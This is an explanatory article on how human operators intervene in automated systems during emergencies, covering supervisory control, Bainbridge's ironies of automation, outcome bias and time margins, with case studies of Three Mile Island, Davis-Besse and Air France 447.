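# Human intervention in automated systems during emergencies

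## What operators do when an automated system meets an emergency

Automation is the use of machines, now mostly computers, to do work that people once did. Automated systems run power stations, fly airliners for most of a flight, balance electricity grids and trade shares. In nearly all of them, a person called the operator remains responsible for the result, whether on board, in a control room or far away. In an emergency, the operator may intervene by taking an action that changes what the running system would otherwise have done. Automation can also intervene in a person's control of a machine.

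Control can shift between a driver and a car's automation in several ways during a single motorway drive. The driver has switched on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front. A van drifts into the lane, the cruise control does not react, and the driver brakes. Cancelling or countermanding automation in this way is an override. Later, heavy spray blocks the car's sensor, a chime sounds and the cruise control switches itself off. This is a handover of control from the machine to the person, in this case a sudden one. Later still, the driver is looking down at a phone when the traffic ahead stops, and automatic emergency braking intervenes in the driver's control of the car and brings it to a halt.

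To override automation that is still working, an operator has to judge that it is acting wrongly, and that judgement may itself be wrong. A sudden handover requires no such judgement because the problem has already occurred, and the outcome depends on whether the operator is ready for it. With emergency braking, the designers decided in advance when the system's action should take priority over the driver's, so a false sensor reading can stop the car unnecessarily.

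### Supervising instead of doing

Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control. The computer handles moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and motors, while the person sets the goals, watches, and occasionally adjusts the program or takes the controls directly. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined the idea for remotely operated undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. Divers were then reaching the limits of safe depth and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot, so having a person supervise a computer was the practical choice.

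Sheridan and Verplank distinguished two ways for a person and a machine to divide work. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they do the same task at different times and hand it over to each other. Cruise control is traded because either the driver's foot or the computer sets the speed. Lane-keeping assistance that puts a gentle force on the steering wheel while the driver steers is shared because both forces turn the wheels. A warning chime is neither, because the driver still decides and acts alone.

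When a person and a machine trade control, emergencies tend to come at the handover. In an undersea arm under development at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could teach the computer to unscrew a nut, let it run, and take control back at any moment by pulling on the control stick. But by then the stick and the distant arm might be in different positions, and the system needed a transition state to remove the mismatch before the operator could carry on. A person who returns to a task after watching a machine do it faces a similar mismatch between the situation and their idea of it. Shared control, in which both act at once, avoids the handover, but a driver's hands have to stay on the wheel, and driver and machine can pull against each other, for instance when the driver wants to change lanes and the assistance steers to stay in the current one.

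### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle when they have to take over from an automated system. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

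Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. The difference is largely in fine timing, which fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may therefore cause the same swings as a beginner when taking over. That operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction.

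Operators' knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and they also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over after an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Vigilance research shows that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic difficulty is that owners install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, yet they expect a person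 to check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, so the operator discovers the problem only after it has become serious.

The cases that reach the operator are the hard ones, because the automation has handled the rest. Something is usually wrong with the process, and the usual actions may not work. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but has lacked practice. Simulators and written procedures help only with faults that somebody has foreseen, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending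 on operator training.

This argument draws on other people's studies, and some parts are better supported than others. The limits of vigilance were well established. Loss of skill is harder to attribute to automation, because a proper test would have to keep one group of operators away from manual control for a long period while a comparable group kept practising. Most of the evidence instead compares pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who seldom do. Some skills also return quickly. People who resume a laboratory tracking task after a year or two recover in about 15 minutes, which is helpful in a factory but not much use to a pilot who has thirty seconds to act. Operators themselves seem to have felt the problem. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

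More training and better procedures, the obvious remedies, may also add to the problem. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that Bainbridge's idea of a solution that increases the problem also applies to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits machines to people, and to its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

Researchers now call much of this the out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise a task instead of doing it. The problem appears when the operator takes control without a current picture of the situation, and driving-simulator experiments have since measured the resulting delay. Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or action without checking it against other evidence. Even an operator who is aware of the situation can believe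 an incorrect display. Examples of automation bias include a driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign and one who overlooks a hazard because no warning sounded.

### Judging an intervention

Whether an intervention helped or made things worse depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody saw that course of events, so investigators have to reconstruct it. They can rerun the event in a simulator, calculate what the machine would have done next, or look for a similar event in which nobody stepped in. These reconstructions range from solid to close to guesswork. An intervention may have helped even if the outcome was bad, since the outcome might have been worse without it.

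People are poor at judging whether an operator acted reasonably on what could be seen at the time without being swayed by the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles after telling them the outcomes. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome should have made no difference, but they rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found a bias in the same direction.

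Lewis and Simmons (2019) write in *Prospective Outcome Bias* that people rate wise decisions poorly when the results are bad and unwise decisions well when the results are good. In the table, a driver overrides cruise control in four ways.

| | The override helped | The override made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable on what the driver could see | The driver sees a stationary lorry, brakes, and stops in time. | The driver brakes hard for what looks like a child. It is a plastic bag, and the car behind runs into the back. |
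| Unreasonable on what the driver could see | The driver stamps on the brake in a temper, without looking, and so misses a deer. | The driver swerves at a routine chime, without looking, and hits a car in the next lane. |

Judging by results alone means blaming the driver who braked for the bag and excusing the one who missed the deer. The distinction also affects the remedy, because when a reasonable action did harm, the fault probably lies in what the operator could see or had learned to expect, and replacing the operator would change little.

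### Time available and time required

Some emergencies unfold faster than any person can respond. The time available is how long the operator has before harm is unavoidable, and the time required is how long the operator needs to notice, understand and act. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, a manual for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), subtract the time required from the time available to get the time margin. They rate time as "inadequate" if the margin is negative, "barely adequate" if it is zero, and, at the top of the scale, "expansive" if it is larger than the time required. They warn analysts not to count only the instant of decision, because operators also need time to find the right instruments, make sense of them and talk to colleagues.

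Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when a stationary lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead. The cruise control does not react to it. Under full braking, at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so the driver has the other 60 metres, or two seconds, in which to start braking. An attentive driver might need 1.5 seconds to see the lorry, realise that it is not moving and press the pedal. This leaves half a second to spare, and the car stops 15 metres short. A driver who has been leaving the road to the cruise control might need three seconds. The brakes then come on one second too late, and the car hits the lorry at about 76 km/h, instead of 108 km/h without braking.

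Both the time required and the time available vary, because people and emergencies differ. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC (2022), therefore treats running out of time as a separate source of failure, alongside mistakes in detecting, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating between teams. If P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of such a mistake and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). With a 2 per cent chance of a mistake and a 10 per cent chance of running out of time, the overall probability is 11.8 per cent. Halving the chance of a mistake through better training lowers this only to 10.9 per cent, so when time is the main constraint, greater skill helps little unless it also makes the operator faster.

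The inputs to these calculations involve a good deal of judgement. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) describe in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* how the NRC had a laboratory ask a handful of specialists how to estimate the two times, mostly in one workshop of two and a half hours.

Bainbridge's argument can be described in terms of the time an operator needs and the time available. An operator who has been out of the loop needs more time because they must first work out what is happening, and a controller that masks a fault leaves less time to respond. Whaley and colleagues treat the operator's perception of the time left separately, as part of stress. An operator who believes that only seconds remain when there are minutes may rush into a harmful intervention.

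Bainbridge argued that the response must be automatic when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the automation can do it to reach a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. An aircraft in the air cannot reach a safe state quickly, so a person or an automated system has to keep flying it.

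The time an operator needs to respond becomes a serious problem when the operator is impaired, meaning currently unable to do the task safely because they are unconscious, disoriented, drowsy, intoxicated, ill or overloaded. That time may then have no upper limit, so any rescue has to come from the machine or another person. The machine can stabilise the situation, a limited intervention that removes the immediate danger and leaves the task with the operator or soon returns it. It can also take over, which means assuming the whole task, including the choice of where it ends.

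## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back the automatic emergency cooling

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, after the operators overrode an emergency cooling system that had started automatically and was working. The unit was a pressurised water reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pumps drove water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heated a separate supply, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tall tank called the pressuriser was connected to the reactor's circuit and was normally about half full of water, with a cushion of steam on top.

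Shutting down a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island does not make it safe straight away. Control rods stop the chain reaction almost at once, but radioactive material in the fuel at first still gives off about 6 per cent of the heat the reactor produced before shutdown, and the core needs cooling long afterwards.

### From the first alarm to the closed valve

At about 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped while the reactor was running at 97 per cent power. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor water could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened. After eight seconds, the control rods dropped into the core. By 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close again, and up to then the plant had behaved as its designers intended.

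The valve stuck open, and steam and water escaped through it without anyone in the control room knowing. A panel light led the operators to think the valve had shut, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close.

Two minutes into the accident, with the pressure down from its usual 149 bar to about 110, the high-pressure injection pumps started automatically and pushed some 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor circuit. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, saw the water level in the pressuriser rising fast and concluded that the pumps were adding too much. About two and a half minutes after they had started, he shut one down and cut the other's flow to less than 380 litres a minute.

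Over the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 121,000 litres, more than a third of its capacity, through the open valve and a drain line that the operators had opened to lower the level. The loss averaged 1,200 litres a minute. Injection at the full rate would have supplied three times that amount, but the throttled pump supplied less than a third of it. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left injection alone, even with the valve stuck open, and these flow rates support that conclusion.

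The crew had other evidence of a leak. Under an emergency procedure, a temperature of 93 °C in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 141 °C. The operators discounted the reading because a slightly leaking valve had kept that pipe hot for some time. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. But more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, nobody could silence the trivial ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

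Shortly after 5 a.m. the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and switched off two at 5:14 and the others at 5:41. Until then the moving mixture had cooled the fuel. Once it stopped moving, the steam and water separated, leaving the top of the core dry.

At 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, somebody closed the block valve, a backup in the same line. It is unclear who thought of it. A Babcock & Wilcox representative had asked about the block valve in a telephone call shortly after 6. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. On the first two accounts, the idea came from somebody who had not been working all night from the wrong diagnosis. The operators did not restore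 full injection for almost another hour, and they kept it on for only 18 minutes.

About half of the core melted, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The damage was far worse than the President's Commission thought in 1979, when it estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods and cited a study that put the melted fuel at a few tons at most. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable effects on health.

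The operators had more than an hour and a half after the override to reverse it, since the core began to overheat between an hour and three-quarters and two hours after the accident began. They did not do so because they were confident that the reactor had plenty of water.

### Why the reactor looked too full

Unit 2 had no instrument for measuring the water level in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC, nobody had seen a need for one because the vessel was always full in normal running. Operators inferred the level from the water level in the pressuriser. A good level there means that the core is covered, as long as the only steam in the circuit is the cushion at the top of the pressuriser.

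A leak at the top of the pressuriser breaks this connection in two ways. Steam escapes through the hole, the pressure above the water falls, and water flows in from the rest of the circuit, so the level rises while the total amount of water shrinks. The falling pressure also lowers the boiling point. About six minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped to about 93 bar, at which water boils at roughly 307 °C, the temperature of the water leaving the core. Steam formed in the reactor circuit and pushed more water into the pressuriser. Devanney points out in *A Little Background*, a blog history of the accident, that the steam could not follow because the connecting pipe dipped and rose again like the trap under a sink. The gauge correctly showed a full pressuriser while the core was running out of water.

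Operators had learned to fear a full pressuriser. When water fills the pressuriser, there is no steam cushion left and the circuit is "solid", meaning completely full of water. Water hardly compresses, so a little extra pumping or heating then produces a large swing in pressure, which can damage the pipes. On the training simulator, pressure and water level always rose and fell together. According to Devanney, the simulator stopped if a trainee let the circuit go solid.

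People still disagree about how far the training excuses the operators. The President's Commission called their training deficient but also held that their improper actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. Derivan (2014) argues in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* that the training itself was the root cause. He was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, when his crew made the same mistake 18 months before Three Mile Island. He writes that an operator who let injection continue in that situation would have failed the manufacturer's certification exam. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, taught a rule that was right for leaks low in the circuit, but neither it nor its competitor Westinghouse understood what a leak at the top of the pressuriser would do.

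Derivan has an obvious interest in this verdict, but his evidence is good. All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse accepted the decision to stop injection, and a company memo from November 1977 confirms that they had acted as trained. He also suspects that the official investigators played down the manufacturer's part because a lawsuit was coming, but he offers only inference to support this. He argues persuasively that Frederick's action at four and a half minutes was reasonable given what Frederick could see and had learned, though it did great harm. The operators' conduct over the next two hours is harder to excuse, since the hot pipe and the water in the sump were inconsistent with a reactor that was too full.

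### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977 Davis-Besse lost feedwater to one of its steam generators, and its relief valve also stuck open. The crew stopped the emergency injection after about three minutes. Then they noticed that the pressure was very low while the pressuriser read full, a combination the simulator had never produced. About ten minutes in, by Devanney's account, Derivan realised that water was boiling in the core, but he still did not know why. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure was rising in the containment building, which meant a large leak, and he ordered the block valve closed.

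| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Emergency injection starts | about 3 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Operators stop or throttle it | about 6 minutes | about 4½ minutes |
| Operators close the block valve | just over 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Result | no serious consequences | about half the core melted |

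Low power helped a great deal, because a reactor running at a tenth of the power leaves roughly a tenth as much heat to remove after shutdown. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. But the core at Three Mile Island stayed covered for well over an hour after running at nearly full power, which suggests that closing the block valve after 20 minutes would have been soon enough there too. Derivan's crew did better mainly because they treated the contradiction between pressure and level as a sign that they had misunderstood what was happening. Even after they understood the leak, their training left them reluctant to turn injection back on, because the pressuriser read full.

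The memo was one of several warnings. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, had worked out on paper how the water level could rise while pressure fell, and an NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to be misled. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed any of this on to the plants before March 1979.

### Better procedures, and rules for stopping a safety system

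Before the accident, plants based their emergency procedures on events. The crew decided what kind of accident they had and followed the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. Afterwards the American industry rewrote the procedures to be based on symptoms. The crew now checks a short list of vital conditions, including whether the core has enough cooling and whether the steam generators can carry the heat away, and restores whichever is failing without first having to know the cause. At Three Mile Island, a crew working this way would have had to respond to water at its boiling point, whatever they believed about the relief valve. The method depends on instruments that measure these conditions, and plants had to install some of those instruments.

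The NRC also restricted when operators could turn injection off. Its *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued to plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors eight days after the accident, required injection that had started on low pressure to run for at least 20 minutes. After that, operators could stop it if the water throughout the circuit was at least 28 °C below its boiling point, but they had to restart it if they lost that margin. They could also stop it once both low-pressure pumps had delivered a strong, stable flow for 20 minutes. They could no longer rely on the pressuriser level alone. During the accident, Frederick had intervened after two and a half minutes, and the water reached its boiling point soon afterwards.

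Operators eventually have to stop injection because cold water pumped in at high pressure can strain the reactor vessel, so an outright ban on stopping it would not have worked. The 20-minute minimum did not last. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979) describes how the regulator's staff and the reactor makers agreed that the rule needed no arbitrary running time.

The April bulletin required operators to keep at least one coolant pump running in each loop, because switching them all off had uncovered the core. The reactor manufacturers then calculated that with some small leaks, running pumps would drive more water out through the hole, so the NRC told operators to stop every pump immediately. By October the participants thought "immediately" was too strict, because operators needed time to tell a leak from other causes of low pressure. Even without alarms or a deadline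 of minutes, the experts had given operators two opposite instructions within seven months and begun to revise the second.

### Designs that do not count on the operator

Engineers can also design a plant so that its safety does not depend on quick human action. In an accident analysis, they may "credit" an operator's action, meaning that they count on it to keep the plant within its limits. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, restricts this by setting deliberately cautious minimum times for the crew's response. These include an interval for recognising and diagnosing the event, which is longer for rarer accidents, plus time for carrying out each action. If the analysis shows that the plant would reach a limit sooner than that, the designer has to automate the response. For example, if the minimum is 20 minutes and the core would overheat in 15, the designer may not count on the operator,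 even if a practised crew usually does the job in five.

A rule about which operator actions designers may count on would not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The emergency injection started automatically and on time. The harm came when operators cut it back, which nobody had counted on them to do, and such a rule does not stop operators from taking other actions. Only a restriction on stopping the system, or training that removes the reason for stopping it, addresses that.

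Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself passively for 72 hours after an accident, using gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure, with no operator action or outside power. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by NRC staff, distinguishes such passive features from inherent ones, which are properties of the materials. In many reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the core heats up. The review notes that passive equipment can still fail through human error, because maintenance workers may leave a valve closed or refit a part wrongly. At Three Mile Island's Unit 2, two closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater for the first eight minutes. Investigators could not establish why they were closed. Workers may have failed to reopen them after a test two days earlier, or somebody may have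 closed them by mistake, either in the control room early in the accident or from controls elsewhere after the test. The blockage made little difference to the outcome, but it would matter much more in a plant that relies mainly on natural flow through such a line.

US rules for new reactors are moving in the same direction. Part 53, the licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC proposed in October 2024, would require applicants to identify every safety function and show how they divide these functions among automatic equipment, passive features, inherent properties and people. Dickerson and colleagues report a suggestion that when a design's makers say it needs no human action, regulators should also test how well it withstands human mistakes. The design would then have to stay safe if operators took a wrong action, as well as if they took none.

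### A night when the plant needed its operators

The loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985 seems to weaken the argument for leaving operators out. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) covers the event. At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main feedwater pumps failed. The other was on manual control because of an earlier fault, so the automation could not speed it up, and the operators' attempt to do so fell short, according to an NRC transcript. The reactor shut down. A newly installed pressure instrument then produced a false signal that closed the main steam valves and cut off the steam driving the remaining pump, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS 2005).

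An operator trying to start the backup feedwater pressed the wrong buttons and isolated both steam generators. The two backup pumps ran too fast and tripped, and key valves would not reopen from the control room, so no feedwater was reaching the steam generators. Operators ran to the equipment rooms, opened valves by hand and restarted the pumps before the core was damaged.

People also contributed to this emergency by pressing the wrong buttons, and managers had chosen to restart the plant with the pump problem unsolved. But several pieces of automatic equipment failed together in a way the designers had not provided for, and only people could walk to the valves. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research report for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) say one reason to keep operators in highly automated plants is that somebody must deal with events the designers did not foresee and act as the last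 line of defence when the automation fails.

Designers can hold the same false beliefs as operators. In 1979, many Westinghouse reactors started emergency injection automatically only when pressure and pressuriser level were both low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level stays high, so the automation would have failed to start injection for much the same reason that Frederick cut it back. The NRC had the owners change that logic within weeks of the accident.

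## Air France 447, 2009: the autopilot hands control back

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had disrupted the Airbus A330's airspeed readings, and the autopilot had disconnected, as its designers intended when its measurements disagreed. The pilots suddenly had to take over, and within about a minute they stalled an otherwise sound aircraft. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators overrode automation that was working.

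The fullest reconstruction is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigator. The BEA worked from the two flight recorders, which search teams raised from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years after the crash.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, with the aircraft at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) and a cluster of tropical storms ahead. Two co-pilots remained. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague on the left was 37 and had 6,547, most of them on the A330 and its sister model. The captain had treated the less experienced man as his deputy but never said so in front of both co-pilots.

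The A330 measures its speed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the pressure rises as the aircraft flies faster. On Flight 447, ice crystals entered the tubes faster than the heaters could melt them, the pressure inside dropped, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, though the aircraft had hardly slowed. Such blockages normally clear within a minute or two. The left-hand reading was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby reading for 54, and the right-hand reading for at most 61.

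| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (2:10:05 a.m.) | Co-pilot on the right takes the controls | 35,000 ft |
| 11 seconds | His colleague calls out the loss of the speed readings | climbing |
| 31 seconds | Left-hand speed reading recovers, at 223 knots | about 37,000 ft |
| 46 seconds | Continuous stall warning begins | about 37,500 ft |
| just over 1 minute | Aircraft reaches its highest point | about 38,000 ft |
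| 1 minute 37 seconds | Captain returns | about 35,000 ft |
| 1 minute 55 seconds | Aircraft is falling, fully stalled | about 31,500 ft |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Aircraft hits the sea | 0 |

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying pushed his sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat, almost fully to one side and then the other, and also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees above the horizon within ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. No airliner's engines can sustain such a climb at that height, so the aircraft was losing speed as it gained altitude.

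The pilot may have first pulled back to regain altitude that the aircraft appeared to have lost. The blocked probes also disturbed the altimeter, and the right-hand display showed a loss of about 330 feet that had not happened. It is much harder to explain why he kept pulling, and the BEA offers several possibilities without choosing between them. His attention may have been on the roll or the failure messages, or he may have been half-consciously making the climb above the clouds that he had wanted to make earlier.

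His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He agreed and eased the nose down, which slowed the climb but did not stop it. When the stall warning began to sound continuously, he selected full thrust and pulled back again.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air no longer follows the upper surface, so lift falls and drag rises sharply. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle. Flight 447 instead came down at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. Its angle of attack was above 35 degrees whenever the sensors gave a valid reading. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon when it hit the water.

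### What the pilots lost with normal law

On the A330, the sidestick sends signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces using rules that Airbus calls control laws. In normal law, the computers provide flight-envelope protection, which limits the aircraft's attitude, speed, angle of attack and load factor (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight). The aircraft will not stall in normal law even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

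The protection depends on airspeed. The flight control computers normally use the middle of three readings. If one reading strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. They switch because limits calculated from a false speed could push the aircraft into danger.

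Alternate law kept the limit on load factor but replaced the limit on angle of attack with a stall warning. Pulling back hard, which had been safe a moment earlier, could now stall the aircraft. The change was easy to miss. The co-pilot on the left read "alternate law" aloud from the screen, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant. The BEA suggests that he may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall.

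He also had little room for error. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, a margin equivalent to around 40 knots of speed.

On an older aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall while holding height has to pull harder and harder, and the growing force is a clue that the aircraft is slowing. In alternate law, moving the stick fore and aft still commanded a load factor, and the computers adjusted the tailplane to deliver it, so the pilot of flight 447 felt no such build-up. After the stall warning began, the tailplane moved from 3 degrees to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

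### How a correction can feed an oscillation

Sideways movements of the stick also worked differently in alternate law. In normal law they set a rate of roll, which the computers held, but now they directly moved the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The pilot was not used to this response and had no training in flying by hand at that altitude. A simulation by BEA showed that his own inputs caused the rolling after the first gust.

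When an operator's corrections keep a swing going, engineers call it an operator-induced oscillation, or in aviation a pilot-induced one. The crossover model of the American engineer Duane McRuer explains how it can happen to somebody who is correcting in the right direction every time. People adjust their corrections to suit the machine, and McRuer found that the person and the machine together tend to behave roughly like this:

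L(jω) = ω<sub>c</sub> · e<sup>−jωτ</sup> / (jω)

Here L is the combined response of pilot and aircraft to an error that oscillates at frequency ω, and j is the square root of −1, which lets one formula describe both the size and the timing of that response. The delay τ is the time between a change in the error and the effect of the pilot's reaction. The crossover frequency ω<sub>c</sub> measures how strongly pilot and aircraft together correct the error, and it rises if the pilot makes bigger inputs or the aircraft responds more to each one.

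A correction takes time to build up, because the stick changes how fast the aircraft rolls and the bank angle follows. This puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind the error, or π/2 radians. The delay adds another ωτ. At the crossover frequency, the correction is exactly as large as the error. If the total lag there reaches half a cycle, or π radians, the correction arrives when the aircraft has already swung the other way, and it pushes the swing further. The phase margin is the amount of lag still to spare:

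phase margin = π − (π/2 + ω<sub>c</sub>τ) = π/2 − ω<sub>c</sub>τ

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the flight. A pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second has a margin of 1.57 − 0.9 = 0.67 radians, about 38 degrees, so errors die away. If the aircraft becomes twice as responsive and the pilot keeps moving the stick as before, the crossover frequency doubles to 6. The margin becomes 1.57 − 1.8 = −0.23 radians, about −13 degrees, so each swing is bigger than the last. Control becomes unstable at about 5.2 radians per second, when the aircraft is 1.75 times as responsive as before.

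Halving the stick movements would restore the original margin, and letting go for a moment might also restore it if the aircraft is stable. But a pilot who sees the wings swinging is tempted to correct harder, which raises the crossover frequency again. Bainbridge's point that fine timing fades without practice also applies, because judging the size of an input is part of that skill.

The model assumes smooth corrections in proportion to the error, but the pilot's stick kept hitting its stops, so the model illustrates the mechanism better than it describes this flight. According to the BEA, surprise made the pilot's first input too large, and he then needed time to adapt. He had the roll under control about 45 seconds after the handover. The oscillation occupied him while the aircraft lost speed, but it did not cause the crash.

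### The stall warning that stopped in the stall

Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, but they need enough airflow to do so. To prevent false alarms, the designers therefore made the computers treat the angle as invalid when all three speed readings were below 60 knots, which also silenced the stall warning.

Deep in the stall, air met the probes at a steep angle and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, which made the readings invalid. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was in a far worse state than when it began. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. When he pulled back, the warning could stop. From his seat, lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall and raising it seemed to end it. The warning restarted ten times, and BEA found that on at least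 two of those occasions he responded by pulling back.

The captain returned just as the stall warning, the clearest evidence of a stall, stopped. He had missed the climb, and both co-pilots were telling him they had lost control. Like them, he did not identify the stall. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a newcomer who had not shared the crew's wrong diagnosis may have prompted them to close the block valve.

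The 60-knot rule probably did not decide the outcome. By the time the stall warning became intermittent, it had already sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it, and only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. An earlier, less obvious fault was that the warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time, when it should have lasted longer. Such brief bursts were easy to take for a glitch. The computers set the warning's threshold according to the Mach number, and iced-up probes had made this falsely low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees.

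Other displays and sounds pointed away from a stall:

- The flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display that shows where to steer, vanished when the speeds disagreed and came back by itself. When it returned, it was set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, and later to 1,400. By the time the stall warning sounded, the bars were asking for the nose to go slightly up.
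- The message screen listed the systems that had dropped out, but had no message about airspeed, although the computers had detected the problem. It gave a maximum speed and no minimum.
- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

The pilot flying seems at times to have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. An A330 shakes near a stall but not at excessive speed, and his training had associated the shaking with both.

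### Startle and surprise

The BEA attributes the violence of the first inputs to startle, which researchers distinguish from surprise. Startle is a rapid physical and emotional reaction to something abrupt and threatening, with a flinch, a racing heart and sometimes lasting stress. Surprise comes from an event that does not fit what a person expected, and finding a new explanation takes mental effort. A loud bang can startle a pilot who knows what caused it, and a display that quietly goes blank may surprise a pilot without startling them.

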